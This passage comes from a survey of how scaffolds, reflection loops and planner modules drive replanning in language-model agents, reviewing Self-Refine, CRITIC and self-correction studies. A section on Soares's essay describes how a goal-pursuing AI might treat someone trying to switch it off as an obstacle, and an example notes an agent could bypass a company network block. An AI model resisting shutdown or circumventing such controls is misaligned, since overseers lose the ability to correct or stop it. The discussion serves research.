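# Reflection, Self-Critique and Planner Modules as Sources of Replanning in Language-Model Agents

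## Agents, scaffolds and what a revised plan consists of

A language-model agent is software that works through a task in several steps by repeatedly calling a large language model. The model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and continues the text to produce a reply. On its own, it cannot open a file or load a web page, and it retains nothing from one call to the next unless the earlier text appears in the new prompt. An ordinary computer program therefore writes the prompt, reads the reply, runs any command the reply contains, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Developers use these agents to repair software, operate web browsers and search the scientific literature.

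When an agent's first approach fails, it often comes back with a new plan. Sometimes the model decides to replan. In other cases the surrounding program detects the failure, asks the model what went wrong, saves the answer and requests another plan, so the decision to replan was made in advance by a programmer. Developers rely on three main devices for this: loops in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, written reflections that carry over from a failed attempt to the next, and separate planning components. To judge what any of them shows about the model, one first has to know which parts of the agent's work the model does and which the program does.

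### The model and the scaffold

The program around the model is usually called the scaffold. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe it as a loop that formats prompts, routes tool calls, appends their results to the conversation history, and repeats until some condition ends the run. A tool is any function, such as a search engine or a command line, that the model can invoke by writing its name and arguments.

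*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), uses "harness" for the same thing and represents an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model and harness. It divides the harness into six parts: an interface that turns raw signals into readable observations, a context manager that selects what enters the prompt, a control loop, an interface that turns the model's words into operations, a store for plans and logs, and a layer for verification and permissions. The control loop matters most for replanning because it holds the rules for retries, reflection and stopping. The verification layer also matters because an attempt can fail its tests. A programmer can rewrite either part without changing the model.

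A module is a part of the scaffold with one job, such as critique, reflection or planning. A reflection module is usually one more language-model call with a different prompt, often to the same model, rather than the separate system that the word "module" suggests.

The reference case for an agent with no such module is ReAct. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from an agent that receives an observation oₜ at each step t and chooses an action aₜ on the basis of its context, which is everything that has happened so far:

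cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

An agent normally chooses from a set A of actions, such as searching or clicking. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that the model can also write a sentence, which they call a thought. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. It is added to the context, giving cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought, and the model reads it before its next step. The agent therefore cycles through reasoning, action and observation.

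When a ReAct agent changes its plan, the change appears as an ordinary thought. The basic loop has no separate step for detecting failure, diagnosing it or making a second plan. The prompt can still influence how the agent replans. Yao and colleagues include one to six human-written examples in each prompt, and those for question answering contain thoughts that reword an unsuccessful search ("maybe I can search/look up x instead"). A model that rewords its own failed search has therefore already seen this done in its prompt. In one variant, if the agent has not answered a quiz question within seven steps, the program stops searching and takes the majority answer from a batch of runs that reason from memory alone. The paper describes this as letting the model decide when to switch, although a step counter triggers it.

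### Five steps of a revision

Revising a plan after a failure takes five steps: noticing the failure, deciding to continue, diagnosing the cause, writing a new plan, and acting on it. The model, the scaffold and the environment (what the agent acts on, such as a computer, website or game) can each supply some or all of a step.

| Step | Model | Scaffold | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Reads a result and writes that the attempt failed | Runs a test or timer that returns a verdict of failure | Returns an error message |
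| Deciding to continue | Issues another command instead of a final report | Calls the model again until a test passes or the steps run out | Offers another turn, as a game does |
| Diagnosing the cause | Infers a cause from the context, or runs a check | Asks for a cause, or looks up the error code in a fixed list | Names the cause in the message |
| Writing a new plan | Proposes an alternative unasked | Asks for a new plan, or supplies a fallback | Suggests a remedy |
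| Acting on it | Issues commands that fit the plan | Runs the planned steps in order, or rejects others | Permits some commands and blocks the rest |

The environment can also supply part of a revised plan, which is easy to overlook. When no page matches the query, ReAct's Wikipedia search tool returns five similar titles, and that list already provides most of a new plan.

A scaffold can also prompt a model to revise its plan when nothing has failed. *Visually-grounded Humanoid Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent navigating to a goal. After the first turn, the scaffold gives the model its previous plan and instructs it to re-assess that plan first. It advises the model to simplify the plan or write a new one if a clear path has become visible. A resulting change of plan may be sensible, but the scaffold prompts the re-assessment on a fixed schedule.

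Acting is a separate step because a model does not have to follow the plan it has written. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) include both steps in their general formula for an agent in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The model first samples a plan or thought Zₜ from a distribution that depends on its memory Mₜ and observation Oₜ, then samples an action Aₜ from a distribution that depends on Zₜ and Mₜ. The plan influences the action, but the model can still ignore it. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes a log of something close to this. An agent in BabyAI, a game of rooms and objects, writes that it needs a different direction because it may not turn left or right, and moves forward into a barrier. It then writes again that it needs a different direction, and turns left, so someone who read only the first half of each thought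 would count two new plans.

### One blocked server, two agents

Suppose a user tells an agent to install a plotting package on an office computer. The agent has a command line and no special module. It runs the install command, and the installer prints that it cannot reach the public package server. The scaffold copies this message into the context, as it does with every result. The model writes that the server seems to be blocked, recognising the failure from the environment's output. It could reasonably stop here and report the problem to the user, but it decides to continue and issues another command. That command prints the network settings, which list an approved company mirror (a local copy of the server). The model writes that company policy blocks outside servers, plans to install from the mirror, and runs the command to do so. Throughout the run, the scaffold only passes messages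 back and forth.

When a reflection prompt is added, the same model hits the same block, but the scaffold checks the exit code, a number that every command returns to signal success or failure. Here it signals failure, so the scaffold halts the run and sends a fixed message that the last attempt failed, with instructions to explain what went wrong and write a new plan. The model writes that policy blocks outside servers and that the agent should look in the settings for a mirror. The scaffold saves this answer, places it at the top of the next prompt and restarts the task. The model then reads the settings, finds the mirror and installs the package.

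The two logs end in the same command. In the second run, however, the scaffold detected the failure, kept the run going, and required a diagnosis and a plan before the model had shown whether it would offer either. The model supplied the content of both and then acted on the plan. The paragraph headed "Reflection" may well make the second log look more thoughtful, but we can't tell from the log whether the model would have recovered without the prompt. It might have done exactly what the first agent did, or it might have given up. This is apparent replanning, meaning a visible change of plan whose source has not been established.

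The wording of the prompt also matters. Asking "What went wrong" encourages the model to look for a mistake of its own, and here there was none. Asking for a new plan tends to produce one even when the model should stop and ask the user, for instance if the office had no approved mirror and every remaining route meant bypassing the block.

The scaffold and the model both contributed to the replanning. The scaffold's fixed text did not mention mirrors; the model introduced that idea when it answered a question that a programmer had written beforehand. Explaining each step therefore requires identifying both what caused it to happen and what supplied its content. The answers can change from one generation of models to the next. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, verification and recovery into the model itself, so a behaviour that once needed a reflection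 prompt may later appear in a plain loop.

### Why attribution matters

People cite adaptive replanning as evidence that an AI system pursues goals. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes this inference in his essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023). He observes that long tasks in a complicated world keep running into surprises. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would not reliably reach its original one. Systems that succeed must therefore be good at getting past obstacles and turning back towards the same target. He calls this visible pattern "wanting" in the behaviourist sense.

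Soares calls his own statement of the claim vague, treats wanting as a matter of degree, and says nothing about inner states resembling human desire. He requires the outcome to come about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, so a single recovery is not enough. He thinks the target need not be the one the developers trained for or asked for, and therefore warns that a system with a general skill at removing obstacles would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

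The best objection appears in the LessWrong comments on the essay. If a model merely gives good answers when asked how to reach X given the latest obstacles, connecting it to machinery that carries out those answers produces a system that meets Soares's definition. But whoever writes the prompt can replace X with Y, and the model will plan for Y just as readily. The commenter accepts that one may call this wanting, but denies that it is the kind that arguments about AI risk depend on, because those arguments assume that people cannot control what the system wants. Another commenter replies on Soares's behalf that it depends on what one counts as the system. The model alone might have no worrying goal, while the model together with a scaffold that keeps asking it for the next step might have one.

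Both commenters seem to be right, but about different systems. If the scaffold ordered the revision, as in the second office run, the recovery is still evidence about the whole agent, which is what acts on the world. It is much weaker evidence about the model, because it doesn't show whether the model would return to the target under another scaffold, or whether an operator could remove the persistence by deleting a loop. The first run is stronger evidence about the model, though it is a single case.

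Some researchers doubt that behaviour can settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, and that a score indicates only how well some formal model of an agent fits the system under study. One difficulty they raise, telling a system that lacks a goal from one that lacks the ability to reach it, applies directly to replanning. An agent that gives up at the blocked server may have no information about mirrors. Experiments can still address the narrower, causal question of attribution, which is whether a new plan appears only when the scaffold requests one. An experimenter can remove the request and check whether the agent still replans.

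### Where the verdict comes from

The first of the five steps needs a judgement of whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Much of the dispute over whether models correct themselves is about who or what supplies that judgement. External feedback is information about an attempt that comes from outside the model, such as the installer's error message, a failed software test or a comment from the user.

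Oracle feedback is external feedback that draws on the correct answer. Suppose a model answers a school arithmetic problem, and a program with the answer key sends the problem back for another try only when the answer is wrong. The program never reveals the solution, but it determines when the model revises and when it stops, so a correct answer is never revised. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes such set-ups as unrealistic, because nobody has the answer key in ordinary use. The category depends on the experiment, not just the method. In Reflexion, for example, an agent writes itself a lesson after a failed attempt. The paper files Reflexion under external tools when the agent plays games or writes code, and under oracle information when it answers quiz questions.

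In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without external feedback. For example, a model answers an arithmetic problem, and a scaffold that has no answer key asks it to review its work and answer again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the term this way and uses three prompts in a row, which ask for an answer, a review of that answer, and a new answer based on the review. One of its review prompts tells the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", so the prompt doesn't suggest whether the answer is right. Although the scaffold triggers the review, the model has to judge whether anything needs changing.

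## Self-Refine: critique and rewrite within one task

The simplest revision loop needs no tools, environment or memory of earlier tasks. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a language model answer a request, criticise its answer and rewrite it using the criticism, without further training. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the method among the techniques that use extra computation when answering rather than to train a better model.

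### The algorithm

The scaffold calls the same model M with three prompts: p_gen for the first answer, p_fb for feedback and p_refine for the rewrite. Let x be the task and let ∥ stand for joining texts end to end. The model first writes an answer y₀:

y₀ = M(p_gen ∥ x)

In each round t, the model receives its latest answer and writes feedback on it:

fbₜ = M(p_fb ∥ x ∥ yₜ)

Unless a stopping rule ends the run, the model then writes the next version:

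yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ∥ x ∥ y₀ ∥ fb₀ ∥ … ∥ yₜ ∥ fbₜ)

In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N. Its first version adds them one at a time. In its feedback, the model says this is slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which it then uses in the rewritten program.

Madaan and colleagues include the growing history in the prompt for the rewriting call so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The feedback call receives only the task and the latest draft, so in the third round the model can recommend adding something that it removed in the first.

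The stopping rule, stop(fbₜ, t), depends on either the number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a score. The experiments allowed at most four rounds. The scaffold normally returns the last draft, but for some tasks it returns the draft that scored highest in the feedback call. For dialogue, it excludes the first reply from this selection, so it returns a rewrite even if the model rated the first reply best.

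### What people wrote in advance

The model writes each critique and rewrite, but people wrote the prompts, chose the criteria, set the limit on rounds and composed most of the example critiques shown to the model. For dialogue, they listed ten qualities, such as being informative and engaging, and gave the model sample replies with a score and a short explanation for each quality. For mathematics, they picked two problems that an earlier model had got wrong and wrote the explanations and correct solutions by hand.

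Some of these prompts take it for granted that the draft needs work. The examples for speeding up programs include the question "Why is this code slow?", and the readability prompt requests one suggestion for improvement, after which a second prompt tells the model to "fix the code". (The readability task also skips the first answer. It starts from existing competition programs, so in round one the model is criticising someone else's work.)

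In a log in the paper's appendix, GPT-4 had to turn "The food was amazing, I loved it" into a very negative review. Its first draft described the food as atrocious. Its feedback described this draft as already very negative, but still included an instruction to make it more negative. Two rounds later, the draft described the food as revolting, and the feedback listed the words "amazing" and "loved it" as a problem, though they were in the original review and not in the draft. Someone counting revisions would count each of these as an improvement.

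### The results of 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models that have long been superseded. Each cell below gives the percentage for a single call, then for the loop.

| Task | What the percentage counts | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Comparisons won | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue replies | Comparisons won | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
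| Inventing acronyms | Comparisons won | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Speeding up programs | Programs optimised | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making programs readable | Variables with apt names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Sentences from given concepts | Concepts covered | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

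The paper's headline figure, an average gain of about 20 percentage points, combines different kinds of measurements. In the first three tasks, a language model picked the better of two outputs. The dialogue figures for each model add up to 100, so GPT-4's "gain" of 49.2 points is how much more often refined replies won than first replies. People still clearly preferred GPT-4's refined replies when they judged blind and could declare a tie, choosing the refined reply 54% of the time and the first reply 16%. Based on the paper's confidence intervals, the gains were statistically significant in six of the seven tasks for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and three for GPT-3.5.

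The sentiment result also needs some care, because refinement hardly changed whether the review was reversed. An ordinary sentiment classifier classified GPT-3.5's single-call rewrites as having the requested sentiment in every case when the target was positive, and in 92% of cases when it was negative, compared with 93.6% after refinement. The loop mostly made the wording more emphatic, which the judge was instructed to reward.

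Mathematics is the exception, and it matters for replanning because an answer is right or wrong whatever the judge prefers. On a test of 1,319 problems, a gain of 0.2 points is about three problems. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. With oracle feedback, GPT-3.5 improved by 4.8 points and GPT-4 by 0.7. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the use of correct answers. It reports ordinary runs and oracle-feedback runs separately, but describes the mathematics loop as guided by correct answers without making that distinction. If correct answers also guided the ordinary runs, the near-absence of a gain is even more striking.

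Self-Refine tested how much the content of the criticism matters by replacing specific feedback with generic feedback ("Improve the efficiency of the code"), and then by removing feedback while still letting the model rewrite. The score for reversing sentiment fell from 43.2 with specific feedback to 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For acronyms, the scores were 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0. For speeding up programs with ChatGPT, they were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, compared with 23.9 for a single call. Even the full gain from 23.9 to 27.5 was not statistically significant, so this run can't show that specific criticism helps with code. A separate run in the appendix is more favourable to feedback, with two rounds optimising 10.4% of programs without it and 15.6% with it.

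Generic feedback deserves more attention than the Self-Refine paper gives it. Feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code" repeats the task and contains no diagnosis. Any improvement it brings over rewriting without feedback comes from a second request that a programmer could have written in advance.

A hand analysis of 70 runs on code and mathematics found that, of the five steps of a revision, diagnosis failed far more often than acting on the diagnosis. Among the failures, 61% came from feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix and 33% from feedback that put the error in the wrong place. In only 6% did the model receive good feedback and carry it out badly.

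### An instruction that arrives late

The most damaging objection to these results concerns the first prompt. Huang and colleagues re-examined CommonGen-Hard, a task in which the model must write coherent text that includes every word from a list of 20 to 30. The score is the share of those words that appear.

The original first prompt didn't state that the sentence had to use every concept in the list. It consisted of example lists, mostly of about five words, each followed by a sentence that used them, and a reader could infer the rule from these examples. The requirement first became explicit in the feedback prompt, which the model received after it had already answered and which included the question "what concepts from the concept list are missing from the sentence".

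Huang and colleagues added the line "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts" to the first prompt, then ran both versions on a somewhat later ChatGPT model.

| First prompt | One call | After refinement (seven calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first published | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the full requirement | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One call with a complete instruction scored about 20 points higher than seven calls with an incomplete one. Refining the answer from the complete instruction then made it worse.

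The drop from 81.8 to 75.1 is weaker evidence than the rise before it. Madaan and colleagues report intervals of about nine points either way for their own ChatGPT scores on this task, so the 6.7-point drop could be partly noise. The new instruction also changed two things at once, because it asked for a paragraph where the original examples had shown a single sentence, and 25 words fit more easily into a paragraph. The refinement examples still rewrote single sentences, which may have led the model to shorten its paragraph and drop words. Neither point supports the original claim, because a first prompt can also allow a longer answer.

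In the log of the original experiment, the model appears to notice that it left out several words and to correct the omission. It did find the missing words, but it searched for them because a programmer had specified in the prompt what to look for. Including the same information in the first prompt made most of the search unnecessary. Some apparent revision is therefore the model following an instruction it received late. Crediting the model with the improvement requires putting every requirement from the feedback prompt into the first prompt as well, and measuring the gain that remains.

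Huang and colleagues reran only this one of the seven tasks. They name efficient code and positive sentiment as other requirements that a first prompt can easily state, but the prompts printed in the original paper suggest that their objection applies to some tasks more than others. For speeding up programs, the first prompt already labelled its examples "slower version" and "optimized version", so the aim was clear from the beginning. GPT-4's rise from 27.3 to 36.0 therefore can't come simply from later prompts introducing speed as a goal.

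For dialogue, the first prompt listed the desired traits, which seems to answer the objection. As printed, however, it explained the trait "Interesting" with the words "The response is not interesting", and one of its example replies was "That's just the way it is", which is scored 17 out of 30 in the feedback prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from compensating for a first prompt that gave the model a poor reply to imitate.

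The objection is weakest when stating a requirement does not tell the model how to meet it. A first prompt could ask for an acronym that is easy to pronounce, for example, but the model may still need to see a candidate before it can tell that it is unpronounceable. In one run, the model went from USTACCSF, which it scored at 11 out of 25, to TACC-SIM at 17, then to TACCSF at 12 and TACC-SIMF at 17. Huang and colleagues themselves leave open that self-correction may help with the style or safety of a response. They argue that models are better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than whether an argument contains a mistake. These gains are real, but they are quite different from recovering a failed plan.

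### The loop inside a tool-using agent

Arunkumar and colleagues treat reflection as an ordinary part of an agent's architecture, but none of Self-Refine's seven tasks involves an agent that takes actions. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that do, using τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to look up and change orders or bookings.

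The study focused on its own method but also included a self-reflection baseline inspired by Self-Refine and similar work. The baseline adds a phase in which the model analyses its intermediate outputs and revises them before giving its final response. The study compared this baseline with plain ReAct on four open Qwen models, running each task five times.

The benchmark measures reliability with a score called pass^k, which estimates how often an agent would succeed in all of k separate runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, its score is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs:

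pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The pass^1 score is the ordinary success rate, and pass^5 is the share of tasks the agent solved in all five runs. Each cell gives the percentage for ReAct first, then for the agent with self-reflection.

| Model | Shop, pass^1 | Shop, pass^5 | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2 → 31.3 | 8.7 → 10.4 | 32.0 → 33.2 | 26.0 → 14.0 |
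| Qwen3-14B | 25.2 → 32.1 | 12.1 → 11.3 | 18.4 → 21.2 | 8.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.0 → 26.7 | 10.0 → 7.8 | 30.4 → 25.2 | 14.0 → 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.5 → 42.9 | 20.9 → 18.2 | 24.4 → 28.0 | 10.0 → 14.0 |

Reflection raised the ordinary success rate of the two smallest models, and the 4B model improved greatly on shop tasks. The 32B model did worse on every measure, including a drop of 11 points on shop tasks. The largest model barely changed on shop tasks and improved slightly on airline tasks. Reflection raised the ordinary success rate in five of the eight pairs of model and setting, but raised the share of tasks solved in every run in only three. The 4B model's ordinary success rate on airline tasks barely changed, but the number of tasks it solved in all five runs fell from 13 to 7. One possible reason is that a critique can overturn a sound action as easily as a bad one, and does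 so in some runs but not others.

These results are too limited to establish a general rule about model size. The researchers added the baseline in response to reviewers and do not report its prompt, its number of rounds, or any confidence intervals. With 50 airline tasks, a four-point difference in pass^5 amounts to two tasks. The results do show that adding a reflection step to an agent does not reliably improve it.

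Saeidi and colleagues' own method adds helpers to an agent, which they choose by studying its failed runs. On this benchmark, the helpers mostly put the relevant policy rules and the customer's recent requests into the prompt before the agent decides. The method beat self-reflection on the ordinary success rate in all eight comparisons, which fits the lesson of CommonGen-Hard that information helps more before the answer than after it. However, the comparison favors the new method, because the researchers chose the helpers after examining failures on the same benchmark and ran them on the 72B model even when the agent was much smaller. With the 72B model as the agent, the advantage shrank to a little over one point.

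### Criticism with evidence from tools

A critique can also draw on something the model did not already have. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, kept the cycle of criticising and rewriting but let the model consult a tool before it passed judgement. For factual questions the tool was a web search, and for mathematics it was an interpreter that ran the model's program and returned the result. If 𝒯 is the set of tools and p the prompt, the critique cᵢ of draft yᵢ comes from

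cᵢ ~ M(p ∥ x ∥ yᵢ, 𝒯)

where ~ means that the model samples the text. If the critique finds the answer correct, the scaffold returns it. Otherwise the model writes yᵢ₊₁ from the task, the draft and the critique. On factual questions the loop ran for at most three rounds and stopped early once the answer had stayed the same for two corrections in a row.

The tool supplied only the retrieved text in the "tool feedback". People chose the tool for each task and wrote a prompt with the question "What's the problem with the above answer?", which again presupposes a problem. The model wrote the search queries, read up to 400 characters from the top result and wrote the critique.

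On factual questions, most of the gain came from the search results. Across three sets of questions, the loop raised ChatGPT's score by an average of 7.7 points on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. When Gou and colleagues removed the search engine and had the model generate the evidence itself, the average gain fell to 2.3 points. For the older text-davinci-003, it fell from 5.6 points to roughly zero.

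The results in mathematics were less clear. On the same collection of school problems where Self-Refine had gained 0.2 points, ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. On word problems that come with a table of data, it rose from 75.0% to 89.0% with the interpreter and to 87.0% without it. Most of those gains therefore needed no outside evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's emphasis on external feedback. The gains might reflect genuine self-correction, but Huang and colleagues' objection could also apply, since the examples in the critique prompt may have given the model information about the task that the first prompt left out.

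Running the code also did not protect answers that were already right. On a set of simpler arithmetic problems, correction with the interpreter lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 84.0% to 80.7%, while oracle feedback raised it to 91.0%. The loop could fix many mistakes, but without oracle feedback it broke more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

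## Whether models can correct themselves without outside feedback

A revision loop can lower accuracy because the model may change answers that were already right. Without outside feedback, it has only its own judgement to decide which answers to keep. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested that judgement by running the same loop with and without an answer key, and researchers are still trying to confirm or dispute their findings.

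### The same loop with and without an answer key

After the first answer, the scaffold ran at most two rounds of review and rewriting. The oracle version stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, which the intrinsic version did not have.

The researchers used three tests. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems on which Self-Refine had gained almost nothing. CommonSenseQA has five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts, and the models had to answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

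| Model and test | First answer | With the key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

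Self-correction raised scores only when it used the answer key, and then it raised all of them. Some of the losses without the key are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, so its drop from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K means 13 fewer correct answers, and its drop from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA means four fewer.

The collapse of GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA is probably due in large part to the review prompt, which told the model to "find problems with your answer". Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, so a model told to find a problem can easily switch to another option. They therefore tried three prompts with more neutral wording on two other models. After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo had lost between 0.5 and 1.5 points on GSM8K and between 0.5 and 3 on CommonSenseQA. Llama-2, an open model from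 Meta, still lost more than 20 points on both tests with every prompt. The wording and the model both affect how far scores fall, but no wording raised them.

When a model says it has made a mistake, that is poor evidence that it has found one, as two of the paper's logs show. In the first, GPT-3.5 had counted the absent guests at a party twice, so its total for gift bags was too low. It wrote that it recognised a mistake and corrected the total. In the second, it had correctly calculated that a month's yogurt cost $75. Given the same prompt, it again wrote that it had made a mistake, and replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

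A little algebra shows how demanding the intrinsic version is. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the loop fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

which exceeds p only if

f / b > p / (1 − p)

For GPT-4 on GSM8K, p is 0.955, and the right-hand side of the inequality is about 21. The loop must be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one just to keep the score unchanged. With an answer key, b is zero, so any fix raises the score. A model that starts with very few right answers can break most of them and still improve.

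### What elimination alone would achieve

On multiple-choice questions, the answer key protects right answers and also rules out an option each time it triggers a retry. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) observe in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that even a very simple agent can solve such a question with enough retries, provided it never repeats an answer.

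Simple arithmetic shows how far this would go on CommonSenseQA. After one wrong answer out of five options, four remain, and a random guess among them is right with probability 1/4. If that guess is also wrong, three remain. Two retries therefore recover

1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2

of the errors. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, random elimination would reach 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9%. Starting from GPT-4's 82.0%, it would reach 82.0 + 18.0/2 = 91.0%. The observed scores were 89.7% and 85.5%.

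Oracle-guided correction raised GPT-3.5's score by 14 points, but this was less than two points better than blind guessing. GPT-4 did worse than blind guessing, correcting seven of its 36 errors where guessing would correct 18. This is probably because GPT-4 tends to keep its first answer and the prompt did not say outright that the answer was wrong, whereas a guesser can use the answer key to rule out each rejected option.

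GPT-3.5 may not have been guessing, but the calculation shows that we can't distinguish correction from guessing by its score alone. GSM8K is less open to this objection because an answer can be any number, and there GPT-3.5 recovered about a third of its errors with the key. Some of those recoveries may still have been luck, because the researchers ran the model with random sampling, and a fresh attempt can succeed without any diagnosis of the error.

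### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model may fail to correct a wrong answer because it did not detect the mistake, or because it detected the mistake but could not fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the ability to find mistakes separately from the ability to fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first faulty step in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

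Finding such mistakes takes no expertise, and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked. Five language models did much worse. The best of them, GPT-4, located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions. Its performance also varied widely by task. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about every step before judging it, it scored 90.7% on tracking shuffled objects and 10.3% on logical deduction.

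Accuracy on faultless solutions fell as the number of checks rose. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each check has some chance of reporting a mistake, so more checks make at least one such report more likely. A reflection module that examines every step of an agent's plan would run the same risk of finding fault with a sound plan.

The researchers then gave the model the true location of the mistake and had it go back to that point. Results improved on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that had been right. They concluded that models fail to correct themselves mainly because they cannot find the mistake. The result is persuasive, but the true location is a generous form of oracle feedback, since it also reveals whether there is a mistake at all. Also, except for PaLM 2, the models that searched for mistakes were checking another model's work, so their scores measure criticism in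 general more than self-criticism.

If the difficulty is locating errors, a scaffold might help by changing how the model writes. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts instead of continuous text, so that it can identify the faulty thought and try another path from there. When an oracle identified which answers were wrong, this improved on ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 20–40%. The paper also reports a net gain without an oracle, where the model makes the diagnosis with the help of the boundaries the method imposes between thoughts.

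A model can also correct an error without diagnosing it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and collected their wrong answers. When asked whether its answers were correct, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong. When asked to verify its solutions and correct any errors, it corrected 43 of them. GPT-3.5 recognised far more of its wrong answers (137 of 168) but corrected about the same number (45). Claude presumably reached many of its new answers by solving the problem again, though in a log this could easily look like finding and fixing a mistake.

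Li also gave each model, as a hint, the step that the model had identified as faulty. This lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8. Together with the result of Tyen and colleagues, this suggests that models benefit from being told an error's true location but can be misled by their own guess at it.

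The "accuracy-correction paradox" in the subtitle of Li's paper is a much less secure finding. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt, far more than the other two models, yet corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the question, while weaker models make arithmetic slips that they can spot on a second look. That may well be true, but with only 30 errors, the confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, and these classifications may be unreliable because the study finds that the models are bad at recognising errors.

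The design has a larger gap for anyone deciding whether to add a review step. Li used the answer key to send back only wrong answers, so nobody knows how many right answers the same prompt would have made wrong. DeepSeek-Chat had 470 right answers, and turning just five of them wrong (about 1%) would have cancelled its gain. For GPT-3.5, which had 332 right answers, it would have taken 45 (nearly 14%). A strong model therefore has little to gain from a review and many right answers to lose, whether or not its errors are deep.

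### Models as critics of their own plans

An agent has to revise plans, which arithmetic problems don't test. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) of Arizona State University tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one move at a time and a program can check every step. A second call to GPT-4 judged each plan and explained any fault, and the loop ran until that call approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed.

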